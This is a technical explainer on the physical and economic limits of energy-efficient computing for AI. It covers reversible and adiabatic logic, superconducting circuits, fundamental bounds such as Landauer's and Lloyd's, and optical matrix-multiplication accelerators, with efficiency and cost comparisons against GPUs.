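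The arithmetic in neural networks fits this pattern well. Its basic step adds a product a × b to a running total c, and a machine that still has a and b can undo the step by subtracting the product. This works exactly for whole numbers, but floating-point arithmetic rounds its results, so a reversible chip would have to store the digits that rounding discards or use a different number format.

### Undoing the work

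Landauer considered a computer that kept a record of every step, but concluded that the records would fill its memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). A chip as fast as Nvidia's B300 that saved four bits per operation would fill its 288 gigabytes of memory in about 40 microseconds.

Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to avoid this in 1973. In his method, the machine computes the answer while keeping a record, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards. The backward run returns the working memory to its starting state without erasing anything. Only the answer has to be erased later, and it is often small. For example, multiplying a 10,000-by-10,000 grid of numbers by a list of 10,000 takes 100 million multiplications and additions but produces only 10,000 results.

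Bennett's method takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation and still needs memory for the full record while it runs. In 1989 he showed how to save memory by repeating more of the work. Suppose a program has 1,000 segments. The machine runs ten, saving its state after each, and then runs the first nine backwards to clear their saved states. It has done 19 segments' worth of work to advance by ten, and it holds just one new saved state. It can then treat those ten segments as one large segment and repeat the procedure on ten of these large segments.

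| Grouping | Most states saved at once | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 segments | 1,000 | 2.0 times as long |
| Groups of 10, at three levels | 28 | 6.9 times as long |
| Groups of 2, at ten levels (1,024 segments) | 11 | 58 times as long |

The repeated steps also use energy, so with groups of ten, a reversible machine saves energy only if each of its steps uses less than about a seventh as much as an ordinary step. Neural-network arithmetic could usually avoid the deeper levels, because a chip can undo the intermediate work of each multiplication straight away.

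### Charging a wire slowly

Reversible logic does not save much energy by itself. Markov points out that chips lose 30 to 60 percent of their energy in wires and repeaters, which are already logically reversible because they only pass a bit along. This energy is lost because of how the wires and repeaters charge.

An ordinary circuit connects a wire to the full supply voltage all at once, which is why charging and discharging it wastes CV². Adiabatic charging avoids the sudden jump by raising the supply voltage gradually over a time t, so that the wire keeps up with it. The current I through the circuit's resistance R is then about CV/t, and the heat is

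I²Rt = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

Here RC is the circuit's natural response time, and the formula holds when t is much longer than RC. Gradually lowering the supply voltage returns the charge to the supply. If RC is 10 picoseconds and each ramp lasts a nanosecond, charging and discharging together waste 2 percent of CV², a fiftyfold reduction. Ramps ten times longer waste a tenth as much.

Reversible logic becomes useful at this point mainly because it lets a circuit return charge to the supply, not because it avoids Landauer's limit. Charge can flow back only along a path that the circuit keeps open, and the circuit can keep it open only if it still has the information that set the bit. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains that an adiabatic gate that erases a bit therefore loses the full CV², not just the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. For the logic signals that the industry expects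 in 2030, CV² is about 70,000 times that limit.

Slowing down a real circuit saves energy only up to a point, because the circuit leaks throughout the ramp. As the ramp time t increases, the charging loss per operation shrinks but the leakage loss grows in proportion to t. The total loss is lowest when the two are equal. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) shows that this minimum scales with the square root of the ratio between the circuit's response time and its leakage time. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore requires making that ratio a hundred times smaller and running the circuit ten times slower.

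Adiabatic circuits have other drawbacks. Most designs carry each signal on two wires, one the opposite of the other, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. They also charge every signal in every cycle, as Thornton notes, whereas an ordinary circuit uses switching energy only when a signal changes. If a tenth of the signals change in each cycle, an adiabatic circuit has to recover over 90 percent of its energy to match an ordinary one. The supply that generates the ramps must also waste very little energy.

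In *Common Mistakes in Adiabatic Logic Design and How to Avoid Them*, Frank argues that most circuits described as adiabatic aren't, because the energy they lose does not approach zero as they run more slowly. He later modelled what a fully adiabatic design could achieve with the transistors on the industry's roadmap. In a 2023 talk for Sandia National Laboratories, he put the loss at about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switching event, which is 2,400 times less than conventional logic at the end of the roadmap and below the 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules that a reliable ordinary switch needs.

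In the model, this efficiency occurs when a square centimetre of chip uses a hundredth of a watt. It would then perform 10¹⁷ switching events a second, about a quarter of what a conventional chip could do with 100 watts. The difference in speed is this small because the conventional chip must leave most of its transistors idle at any moment to avoid overheating. But the model leaves out the extra circuitry for reversible logic, the losses in the power supply and one kind of leakage, so the real gain would be smaller.

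### When slower is cheaper

DeBenedictis (2014) explains in *A different way to formulate computing* that an adiabatic circuit's energy per operation is proportional to its clock speed, and its power is proportional to the square of its clock speed. Running a chip at half speed therefore cuts its power to a quarter, and two such chips do the original work with half the power. Whether this saves money depends on what the second chip costs.

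Let K be the chip cost and E the electricity cost of a job at normal speed. If the chips run s times slower and the buyer gets s times as many, the job costs

K × s + E ÷ s

Slowing down helps only if E is larger than K, and the best slowdown is √(E/K). The table starts from an H100, where $95 of every $100 pays for the chip and $5 for electricity. Its figures are based on the generous assumption that an adiabatic chip costs no more than an ordinary one and uses the same energy at normal speed.

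| Chip cost | Electricity | Total at normal speed | Ten times slower | Best slowdown | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 | $5 | $100 | $950.50 | none | $100 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | $50.50 | none | $10 |
| $0.95 | $5 | $5.95 | $10.00 | 2.3 times | $4.36 |
| $0.05 | $5 | $5.05 | $1.00 | 10 times | $1.00 |

At today's prices, the trade makes computing nearly ten times more expensive. It saves money only once chips are more than 19 times cheaper relative to the electricity they use. That ratio has barely moved, but it would fall if CMOS efficiency stalled while chips kept getting cheaper or lasted for decades.

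With adiabatic circuits, electricity would then no longer set a fixed minimum cost for computing, but progress would be slower. At the slowdown that minimizes the total cost, that cost is 2√(KE), so the price of chips has to fall fourfold to halve the cost of computing.

The trade looks better where power or cooling is scarce. *Quantum Computer Control using Novel, Hybrid Semiconductor-Superconductor Electronics* (2019) describes how an adiabatic chip can run ten times slower with a hundred times as many gates, producing ten times the output for the same total power. A conventional chip at the same voltage would gain nothing from the extra gates, because switching them would exceed its power limit. Adiabatic logic could therefore make it practical to stack many layers of transistors, though the buyer would pay for a hundred times as many gates to get ten times the output.

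### What working chips have recovered

Vaire Computing, a London start-up that now employs Frank, has built the most complete adiabatic system so far. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator supplies the voltage ramps and takes back the charge. In the Science News article *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank said that no earlier chip had combined reversible logic with a resonator.

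Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost in each cycle. An ordinary circuit has a factor of 1. The share recovered is

1 − 1 ÷ recovery factor

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a simple array of capacitors recovered 44 percent of the energy (a factor of 1.77) and a circuit that adds numbers recovered 29 percent (a factor of 1.41). Simulations had predicted 50 percent (a factor of 2). The chip uses an old 22 nm process and handles data at 500 MHz, well below the speed of current GPUs.

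A factor of 1.41 is half a doubling in energy efficiency, or about a year of normal progress for AI chips. It would cut an H100's electricity bill from $5 to $3.55, and a 1.5 percent increase in the cost of the chip would cancel the saving. The comparison may also overstate the adder's energy savings. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the baseline as a standard square-wave power supply, which is not the same as a conventional adder optimised to save energy.

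Still, Vaire had not yet tried to build efficient logic. Earley, the company's co-founder, told Clarke that the team put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple (*Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). A second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area. In March 2025 the company planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028 (von Hippel, 2025, *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*). But in April 2026 Peddie still described Vaire's silicon as a proof of concept (*Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*), and the company's news list up to September includes no results from the second chip.

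Earlier experiments had recovered more energy in simpler settings. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) cites measurements of a fivefold saving in one family of adiabatic circuits made with a 130 nm process. Simulations by Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) showed a tenfold saving. These savings are far below the theoretical gain of up to 4,000 times that von Hippel mentions, and the power supply is the main difficulty. Frank's resonator design lost very little energy in simulation, but the simulation used a simple model of the circuit that the resonator had to drive.

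Designers also have little software for making adiabatic circuits. Thornton found few programs that could turn an ordinary circuit into an adiabatic one, and none that chose the design based on its energy use. RENESIS, which he released in August 2026, does both. He expects adiabatic circuits to suit repetitive calculations, with ordinary logic handling control. That would fit AI chips, which repeat the same arithmetic many times.

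### Superconducting logic

Ordinary chips use most of their energy moving signals along wires. Superconductors could save that energy because they carry current without resistance when they are cold enough. The switch in superconducting circuits is a Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. When the current through it exceeds a critical value, the junction lets through one quantum of magnetic flux and produces a voltage pulse lasting a few picoseconds. In single-flux-quantum logic, a pulse within a clock cycle means 1 and no pulse means 0. Such circuits can run at tens of gigahertz.

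The energy per switch is roughly the critical current times the flux quantum. For a typical current of 0.1 milliamps, that is

10⁻⁴ × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

The adiabatic version, called the quantum flux parametron, switches gradually instead of with a sudden pulse. Researchers at Yokohama National University have measured its energy use at about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction at 5 GHz, and have built a small processor with more than 20,000 junctions. Unlike adiabatic CMOS, these circuits save energy at speeds above those of ordinary chips.

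Most of the energy goes to cooling. Niobium circuits work at about 4.2 kelvin, where even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules to remove one joule of heat. Real ones need several hundred or more. The figures in the table are based on 400 joules per joule of heat removed and ten junctions per logic gate.

| Logic | Energy per gate | Energy including cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CMOS signal, 2030 roadmap | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |
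| Single-flux-quantum | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |
| Adiabatic superconducting | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ J |

When the energy used for cooling is included, the standard version has no advantage over CMOS in logic, so any savings would have to come from using less energy to move data. The adiabatic version is still about 35 times more energy-efficient than CMOS.

Cooling also reduces the advantage claimed for a result from October 2026. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy, with a claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips. A refrigerator that uses 400 joules per joule removed would reduce that advantage to 2,500-fold. The millionfold figure also covers only a single bit, without the circuits that would read and write it. Some reversible superconducting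 circuits have gone below the Landauer limit, but Markov wrote in 2014 that they apparently did not scale to large sizes.

Superconducting circuits also take up a lot of space. A loop that holds a flux quantum needs a certain inductance, which usually requires a long wire. The densest niobium chips have a few million junctions per square centimetre, compared with about 20 billion transistors for simple logic at N2. Even with clocks ten times faster, a superconducting processor would need hundreds of times the chip area for the same output.

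Memory is an even bigger problem. Researchers have reached roughly a million bits per square centimetre with superconducting memory, and at that density the contents of one B300's memory would cover 230 square metres. Practical designs therefore keep their data in ordinary memory chips outside the coldest part of the machine, so reading it still takes most of the energy it would in a conventional computer.

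imec has tried to solve the density problem with niobium titanium nitride, which allows much narrower wires. In 2024 its researchers outlined a shoebox-sized stack of 100 boards that would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second with 500 kilowatts, including cooling. That is 4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 20 times better than Nvidia's Rubin. It is also about a seventh of the central estimate for the limit of ordinary CMOS, though it exceeds the lower limit that follows from the industry's own plans for wires and voltage. The case for superconductors thus depends on how much CMOS can still improve.

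Snowcap Compute, a start-up that raised $23 million in 2025, aims for about 25 times the performance per watt of current AI chips, including cooling, and planned a first basic chip for the end of 2026. Even if it meets the efficiency target, computation won't get much cheaper unless superconducting machines also match the price of silicon chips, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

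### The limits that would remain

A computer that wasted no energy would still have a maximum speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest state takes at least h/4E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The bound depends on the energy the system contains, not the energy it loses, so it applies to reversible computers too. A bit with an energy of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules could flip about 10¹⁸ times a second, hundreds of millions of times faster than today's processor clocks. A bit with an energy equal to the room-temperature Landauer limit could still flip 17 trillion times a second.

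The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the bound to a whole computer in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). If a one-kilogram machine could use all of its mass as energy, it could perform

4mc² ÷ h ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

Hans Bremermann had earlier calculated a similar figure, mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram. Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram in a litre, that is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of ordinary matter turned into radiation in that volume would store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

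AMD's MI455X performs 4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at 4 bits. If it weighed a kilogram, it would be 113 doublings short of Lloyd's limit, which would take nearly 200 years even at one doubling every 1.7 years. Markov considers these bounds too loose to affect practical computers. The bounds also apply to quantum computers, although quantum algorithms need fewer operations for some problems.

Heat would stop progress much earlier. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of plasma at over 500 million degrees, and it would give off about as much power as the Sun if its surface radiated freely. A more ordinary machine, a ten-centimetre cube, can shed 60 kilowatts at 100 watts per square centimetre. That is enough for 2 × 10²⁵ bit erasures a second at the Landauer limit, which is 25 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure. With today's logic signals, it is enough for only about 3 × 10²⁰ switching events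 a second.

Heat also limits reversible computers, but less severely. It escapes through a computer's surface, so the number of operations a conventional computer can do per second grows only in proportion to its surface area A. An adiabatic reversible computer can fill its volume V with gates that run more slowly as the machine gets larger. Each gate's power falls with the square of its speed, so the machine's total operations per second grow as √(AV), as Earley showed in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020). Making a cube 100 times wider would let a conventional computer do 10,000 times as many operations per second and a reversible one 100,000 times as many, but the reversible one would need a million times as much hardware.

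Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's ten-centimetre computer. Each bit could flip about ten billion times in that period, so the computer's parts would have to work almost independently. The speed of light already matters in ordinary data centres. A signal needs at least a third of a microsecond to cross a data centre 100 metres long, and a 2 GHz chip completes nearly 700 cycles in that time.

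## Can light do the arithmetic more cheaply?

Electronic chips use most of their energy to charge wires. Light does not have to charge the channel it travels through, and beams that meet add together without a switch. Optical computers use these properties to multiply and add, operations that make up most of the computation in a neural network. By May 2026, investors had put more than $4 billion into optical computing start-ups, according to *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026). But numbers enter and leave these machines as electrical signals, and converting them to light and back takes energy, so light saves energy only if it does enough arithmetic between conversions.

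### How a mesh of beam splitters multiplies

On an optical chip, light runs along narrow strips of silicon or a similar material, known as waveguides. The amplitude of a light wave can represent a number, and shifting the wave by half a cycle makes the number negative. The basic component is the Mach–Zehnder interferometer, which mixes two beams, delays one of them slightly and mixes them again. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves that arrive out of step cancel. Apart from fixed shifts in timing, inputs x₁ and x₂ produce the outputs

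y₁ = x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ
y₂ = x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

The delay sets the angle θ. At 30 degrees, for example, y₁ = 0.87x₁ − 0.5x₂. The light does four multiplications and two additions as it passes through.

A single interferometer can only rotate a pair of numbers, because the total light coming out equals the total going in. A mesh of N(N − 1)/2 interferometers can perform any rotation of N numbers. To multiply by an arbitrary matrix M, designers split it into three simpler ones, as Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Metadevices that compute*:

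M = U Σ V†

Here V† and U are rotations, and Σ multiplies each number by its own factor. The light passes through a mesh set to V†, then through N filters that apply Σ by dimming each beam, and then through a mesh set to U. The two meshes and the filters have N² adjustable parts in total, one for each entry in the matrix. Since the filters can only dim the light, electronics rescale the answer afterwards.

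Other designs use only brightness. Each input is the brightness of a beam, each weight is the fraction of light that a filter lets through, and a detector adds up the beams that fall on it. A second detector handles negative weights. These designs are easier to keep in adjustment because the waves don't have to stay in step.

An N by N optical core needs N conversions on the way in and N on the way out, and performs N² multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). Doubling N doubles the conversions but quadruples the arithmetic. A core with N = 64 does 32 multiply-adds per conversion, and one with N = 1,024 does 512.

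### When conversion pays for itself

Suppose each input or output costs an energy E, and the core has L inputs and L outputs. The conversion cost per multiply-add is then

2LE ÷ L² = 2E/L

An H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules per 16-bit multiply-add at peak speed. If E is 100 picojoules, L must exceed about 140 before the optical core uses less energy, even if the light uses none. If E is 10 picojoules, L only has to exceed about 14.

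The H100 is a lenient standard for optical machines, which typically work with 4 to 8 bits, because newer chips are much more efficient at that precision. Nvidia's Rubin uses about 0.22 picojoules per 8-bit multiply-add, assuming it draws 2 kilowatts.

| Energy per input or output | Core size to match an H100 at 16 bits | Core size to match Rubin at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pJ | 2 | 9 |
| 10 pJ | 14 | 90 |
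| 100 pJ | 140 | 900 |

Estimates of E differ by more than a factor of 1,000. King and Leleu (2026), in *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks*, assume 2 picojoules for an input and 4 for an output. *LightCode* (2025) gives at most 0.08 picojoules per sample for a pair of 8-bit converters. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) lists a 10-bit output converter that draws 100 milliwatts at a billion samples a second, or 100 picojoules per sample. Depending on the estimate, the break-even size ranges from a handful of channels to several hundred.

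*Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits Toward Artificial Intelligence and Multiple‐Input Multiple‐Output Accelerators* projects that a version of its test chip with *d*² multipliers would draw 19.7*d* + 0.1*d*² milliwatts. That is 5 milliwatts per multiplier when *d* = 4 and 0.18 when *d* = 256. As the chip grows, each multiplier's share of the power for the shared electronics falls, but each still needs 0.1 milliwatts of its own, so the benefit of a larger chip tapers off and the total per multiplier can't fall below that.

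### Holding the weights and splitting the matrix

The simple formula leaves out the energy needed to set and hold the weights. Many optical chips set each weight by warming a short piece of waveguide with a heater, which must stay on while the weight is in use. In the convolutional network above, 1,562 heaters draw 7.8 of the system's 14.1 watts. Each interferometer has two heaters, which together draw 10 milliwatts. If a core processes a billion input vectors a second, holding a weight at that power takes 10 picojoules per multiply-add, seven times the total for an H100. Running ten times faster cuts this to 1 picojoule, but the converters must then run ten times faster too.

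Large networks also have far more weights than any optical core can hold, so the machine must keep loading new ones. If setting a weight costs W and the weight then serves B input vectors before the next one replaces it, the cost per multiply-add becomes

2E/L + W/B

If W, the energy needed to set a weight, is 2 picojoules, setting a weight that is used once takes more energy than the H100's whole multiply-add. Using the weight 100 times reduces this to 0.02 picojoules per multiply-add. Training and large batches of requests allow this reuse, but writing an answer for a single user doesn't. Fetching an 8-bit weight from external memory takes another 40 picojoules, whether light or electronics does the multiplying.

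Skalli and Brunner (2026), in *The thin line for optical neural networks towards broad practical relevance*, point out a related problem with the claim that optics replaces N² work with N. If the matrix is larger than the core, the machine has to cut it into (N/L)² tiles and convert numbers for every tile. A matrix 8,192 numbers wide on a core 128 wide needs 4,096 tiles and about a million conversions, 64 times as many conversions as a single full-size core would need. The conversion energy per multiply-add stays at 2E/L however large the network grows, so the optical advantage depends on the size of the core.

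Designers can lessen this problem by sharing conversions. One recent architecture sends each weight to many input vectors at once and lets the detectors add up a long series of products before a converter reads the total. With 16 colours of light and 16-way splitting at two stages, 272 modulators could perform 4,096 multiply-adds at every step. The developers project 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. However, *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores* (Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that their experiments drove only one weight modulator and one input modulator at a time.

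### What the machines achieve

The most complete optical processor comes from Lightmatter, a US company. Its package contains six chips with four 128 by 128 cores, a million optical components and 50 billion transistors. In *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), Lightmatter reports 6.55 × 10¹³ operations a second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, or 60 percent of an H100's efficiency. In this format, a block of numbers shares one exponent, which suits converters with a limited range. The processor ran standard networks for images, language and Atari games without modification. Liu, Hua and colleagues report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026) that it reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic on one small image test.

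In Lightmatter's cores, light only distributes the inputs, while electronics apply the weights and add up the results, according to *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025).

Lightelligence, where Liu and colleagues work, described its PACE chip in *Nature* at the same time. PACE has a 64 by 64 core, runs at up to 1 GHz, completes a cycle in 3 nanoseconds and achieves an average accuracy of 7.6 bits. Hadia and colleagues list 8.2 × 10¹² operations a second and 2.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, including the lasers. Each input to PACE is a single bit, either light or dark, as Dumé explains in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (2025). Its efficiency looks better than an H100's, but feeding in 8-bit numbers one bit at a time would take eight passes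 and lower it to about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. PACE's strength is its short delay, which lets it solve certain optimisation problems hundreds of times faster than a GPU. Lightelligence has since released a card, *PACE 2*, with a 128 by 128 core and 8-bit output.

Microsoft's analogue optical computer avoids most conversions between analogue and digital. An array of tiny LEDs shines onto a reflective liquid-crystal panel that holds the weights, and detectors add up the reflected light. Analogue electronics then apply the nonlinear step and drive the LEDs again. The signal goes round this loop every 20 nanoseconds until it settles, and the machine converts only the final answer to digital form. Because the loop keeps pulling the signal towards the same answer, it also corrects some of the noise. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow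 and colleagues (2025) used a machine with 16 LEDs, 16 detectors and 256 weights to classify small images. Its answers matched those of a digital simulation of the hardware for 99.8 percent of the images.

The machine performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ operations a second while the loop runs. Each answer settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled it for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise, which lowers the useful rate to about 7 × 10⁸ operations a second. The widely quoted efficiency of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule is a projection for a machine with 100 million weights that performs 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 800 watts. That machine would need nearly 400,000 times as many weights as the current one and a loop about 40 times faster.

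*Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* (Zhou, 2026) reports a processor that performs 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 6 to 7 bits and runs a language model with half a billion weights. The Chinese chip LightGen performs 3.57 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and 6.6 × 10¹⁴ per joule, according to Techdatorom's *chinese researchers develop optical ai chip outperforming nvidia a100* (2025). The German company Q.ANT claims 30 times lower energy use and 50 times the performance of GPUs on complex AI work, according to *Computing at the Speed of Light* (2026), a post on the personal blog The Milo Way. Q.ANT's ratios cannot be converted into operations per joule without a stated speed, power and choice of GPU.

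The table compares these systems with Rubin, which performs 2 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10¹² on 8-bit numbers. Lightmatter's row uses the 16-bit figure, and the other rows use the 8-bit one.

| System | Precision | Operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 16-bit blocks | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 80 W | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.4 |
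| PACE | 1-bit inputs | 8.2 × 10¹² | 3.4 W | 2.4 × 10¹² | 0.3 |
| Microsoft, as built | 9 bits | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, projected | 8 bits | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 800 W | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 55 |
| Zhou | 6–7 bits | 1–6 × 10¹⁵ | – | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ | 37 |
| LightGen | – | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 54 W | 6.6 × 10¹⁴ | 74 |

The two fully packaged processors are less efficient than a current GPU. Every efficiency figure far above a GPU's comes from a projection or a research device.

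### How to count an optical operation

Part of the gap comes from which components researchers count. *Scalable photonic reservoir computing for parallel machine learning tasks* compares optical devices that use from 0.0044 to about 1,000 picojoules per operation, and the lowest figures cover only the processing unit. Morison and colleagues note that the field has no agreed rule for this.

The claimed savings also depend on which GPU figure is used. The paper on the convolutional network with 1,562 heaters reports 36.5 picojoules per multiply-add and describes this as 220 to 330 times less than Nvidia's best GPUs use. But 36.5 picojoules is 26 times what an H100 uses per multiply-add at peak speed. The paper's comparison holds only for a GPU running at less than 0.02 percent of its peak speed.

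An optical network's operations can be hard to count. Some of these networks pass light through a stack of patterned screens with millions of pixels, and their designers call the screens layers of neurons. If the light's amplitudes encode the inputs, the whole stack performs one matrix multiplication, as Ma and colleagues explain. Suppose a stack has ten screens of a million pixels each, takes in 784 numbers and sends light to ten points. A digital program could replace the ten million pixels with one matrix of 7,840 entries, so counting every pixel as an operation would overstate the useful work more than a thousandfold.

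Ma and colleagues propose replacing the optical part with an ordinary digital module that does the task equally well, and comparing energy and speed per completed task. They looked at 16 recent papers in which optics took over part of a neural network. None made this substitution for the optical part alone or stated its speed or energy claims in a way that isolated the contribution of the optics. Without such a test, LightGen's reported 2 million "photonic neurons" are little evidence of its usefulness.

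### The case for much larger optical machines

Physics leaves plenty of room for improvement. Light arrives as photons, and when a detector receives an average of *n* photons, the count fluctuates randomly by about √*n*. Telling 2ᵇ levels of brightness apart therefore takes roughly 4ᵇ photons, so each extra bit of precision requires four times as much light. For 8 bits that is about 65,000 photons, or 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of infrared light. If each detector adds up 128 products, the light uses 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per multiply-add, which is less than the central estimate of the CMOS limit for even a 4-bit multiply-add.

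Optimists also expect models to become large enough to use optical hardware efficiently. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in simulations of transformers, the type of network behind language models, on optical hardware, the energy savings came mainly with large models and large batches. Larger models have wider matrices, so they could fill larger cores. The argument holds if engineers can build those cores, but with today's core sizes, tiling removes most of the benefit.

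*Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a trained model permanently into a block of glass, which could not be reprogrammed. Tiny variations in the glass would encode the weights, and a pulse of light carrying the input would scatter through the block and emerge as the answer. Each weight would take up about one cubic wavelength. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a trillion weights would fit in a cubic centimetre, 10¹⁵ in a cube ten centimetres wide and 10¹⁸ in a cubic metre.

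A model of 10¹⁸ weights would be hard to run on a conventional machine. At the density of today's flash memory, the weights would cover about 250 square metres, and reading them once at a trillion bits a second would take 90 days. The glass would use the weights in place, without fetching them. Fixed hardware like this has become more plausible because companies now use one large model for many tasks and replace it about once a year, so the hardware could be useful for a while.

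Fixed weights can also be built into an ordinary digital chip. The start-up Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, and its chip reportedly runs about ten times faster than a GPU and uses about a tenth of the power. Wright and colleagues reply that such a chip still has to move the intermediate results, including the stored context of each conversation, and that a physical system could also perform those steps. Nobody has yet shown this with glass at a useful scale.

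If the block became obsolete after one year and a GPU of the same price lasted four, the block would have to do four times as much computation per year to match the GPU's cost per computation. Its makers would also have to train the model to tolerate manufacturing errors, or correct them with programmable electronics.

### Why large cores are hard to build

Larger cores do better in the break-even calculation, but they also lose more light. In a common type of mesh, a beam crossing a core of width N passes through N + 1 interferometers in a row. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use a loss of 0.23 decibels, or about 5 percent, for each interferometer. At that rate, about 3 percent of the light remains after crossing a 64-wide core, and about 0.1 percent after a 128-wide one. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 halves the conversion energy per multiply-add but requires about 30 times as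 much light to make up for the extra loss. Better components make larger meshes possible, but at any fixed loss per interferometer, efficiency falls beyond a certain size.

Designers can use many colours of light instead of many interferometers, but then faster sampling leaves room for fewer channels. Small ring-shaped filters usually repeat their response after about 1 terahertz, so all the channels must fit within that range. Each channel needs a bandwidth of about ten times its sampling rate to avoid distortion, so only ten fit at 10 billion samples a second, compared with 100 at 1 billion.

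Morison and colleagues modelled these trade-offs together for the architecture with shared modulators, including amplifier noise and the power of every component in the analogue core. The best designs reach 3.9 × 10¹² operations per joule at 2 bits, 2.5 × 10¹² at 3 bits and 1.4 × 10¹² at 4 bits. Rubin reaches about 1.8 × 10¹³ at 4 bits. Efficiency barely changes between about 10 and 64 colours. Better amplifiers and lower losses where light moves between components would improve efficiency most.

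Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues are more generous. They assume ideal routing and require accuracy comparable to 4-bit weights. If holding the weights also took no power, meshes could reach about 10¹³ operations per joule and ring filters 1.5 × 10¹³. Either would roughly match Rubin, far short of the advantage of 50 times or more in some projections.

Optical parts also can't shrink the way transistors have. Most of these chips use infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres, and an adjustable phase shifter takes up 900 to 2,000 square micrometres. At N2 density, the same area would hold 190,000 to 420,000 transistors, while a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300. The practical gap is much smaller, since an H100 uses roughly 3,000 square micrometres, including storage and control circuits, for each 16-bit multiply-add it can do at once. But electronic circuits shrink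 with each process node, whereas the wavelength of light limits how small optical parts can get. Optics is therefore more likely to provide a one-time improvement than a new series of doublings, unless engineers learn to stack optical components in three dimensions.

Skalli and Brunner see stacking as the most promising route. Stacked electronics overheat, but most losses in an optical block come from scattered light, which does not warm the material, and the heat-producing parts can sit on the surface. Microsoft's machine already sends light through the third dimension. Each of its planned modules would be about four centimetres across and hold up to 4 million weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 250,000 modules.

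### Precision, memory and nonlinearity

Limited analogue precision is a problem for any optical core because small errors add up across a network. *LightCode* puts typical chips at about 6 useful bits and cites accuracy losses of up to 15 percent when designers do not allow for the hardware's flaws. In simulations for *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), converting signals used more energy than the lasers or data movement, and efficiency dropped steeply as precision rose.

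Lightmatter replies that AI developers now use much shorter numbers, which suit analogue hardware. Networks trained with simulated noise also lose less accuracy. Both points are fair, but shorter numbers have also made digital chips more efficient.

Memory is a harder problem. Nobody has a dense, rewritable optical memory, so the weights stay in electronic memory until the machine needs them. Even the few weights inside the core are hard to store. Materials that switch between two solid forms can hold a weight without power, but they absorb some light, offer only a handful of levels and wear out, according to Dushaq, Tamalampudi and colleagues (2026) in *Programmable photonics enabled by ferroionic two-dimensional materials*. They propose a layered crystal in which mobile copper ions would provide many stable levels. The crystal changes the timing of the light with little loss, but its levels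 still vary from one flake to another.

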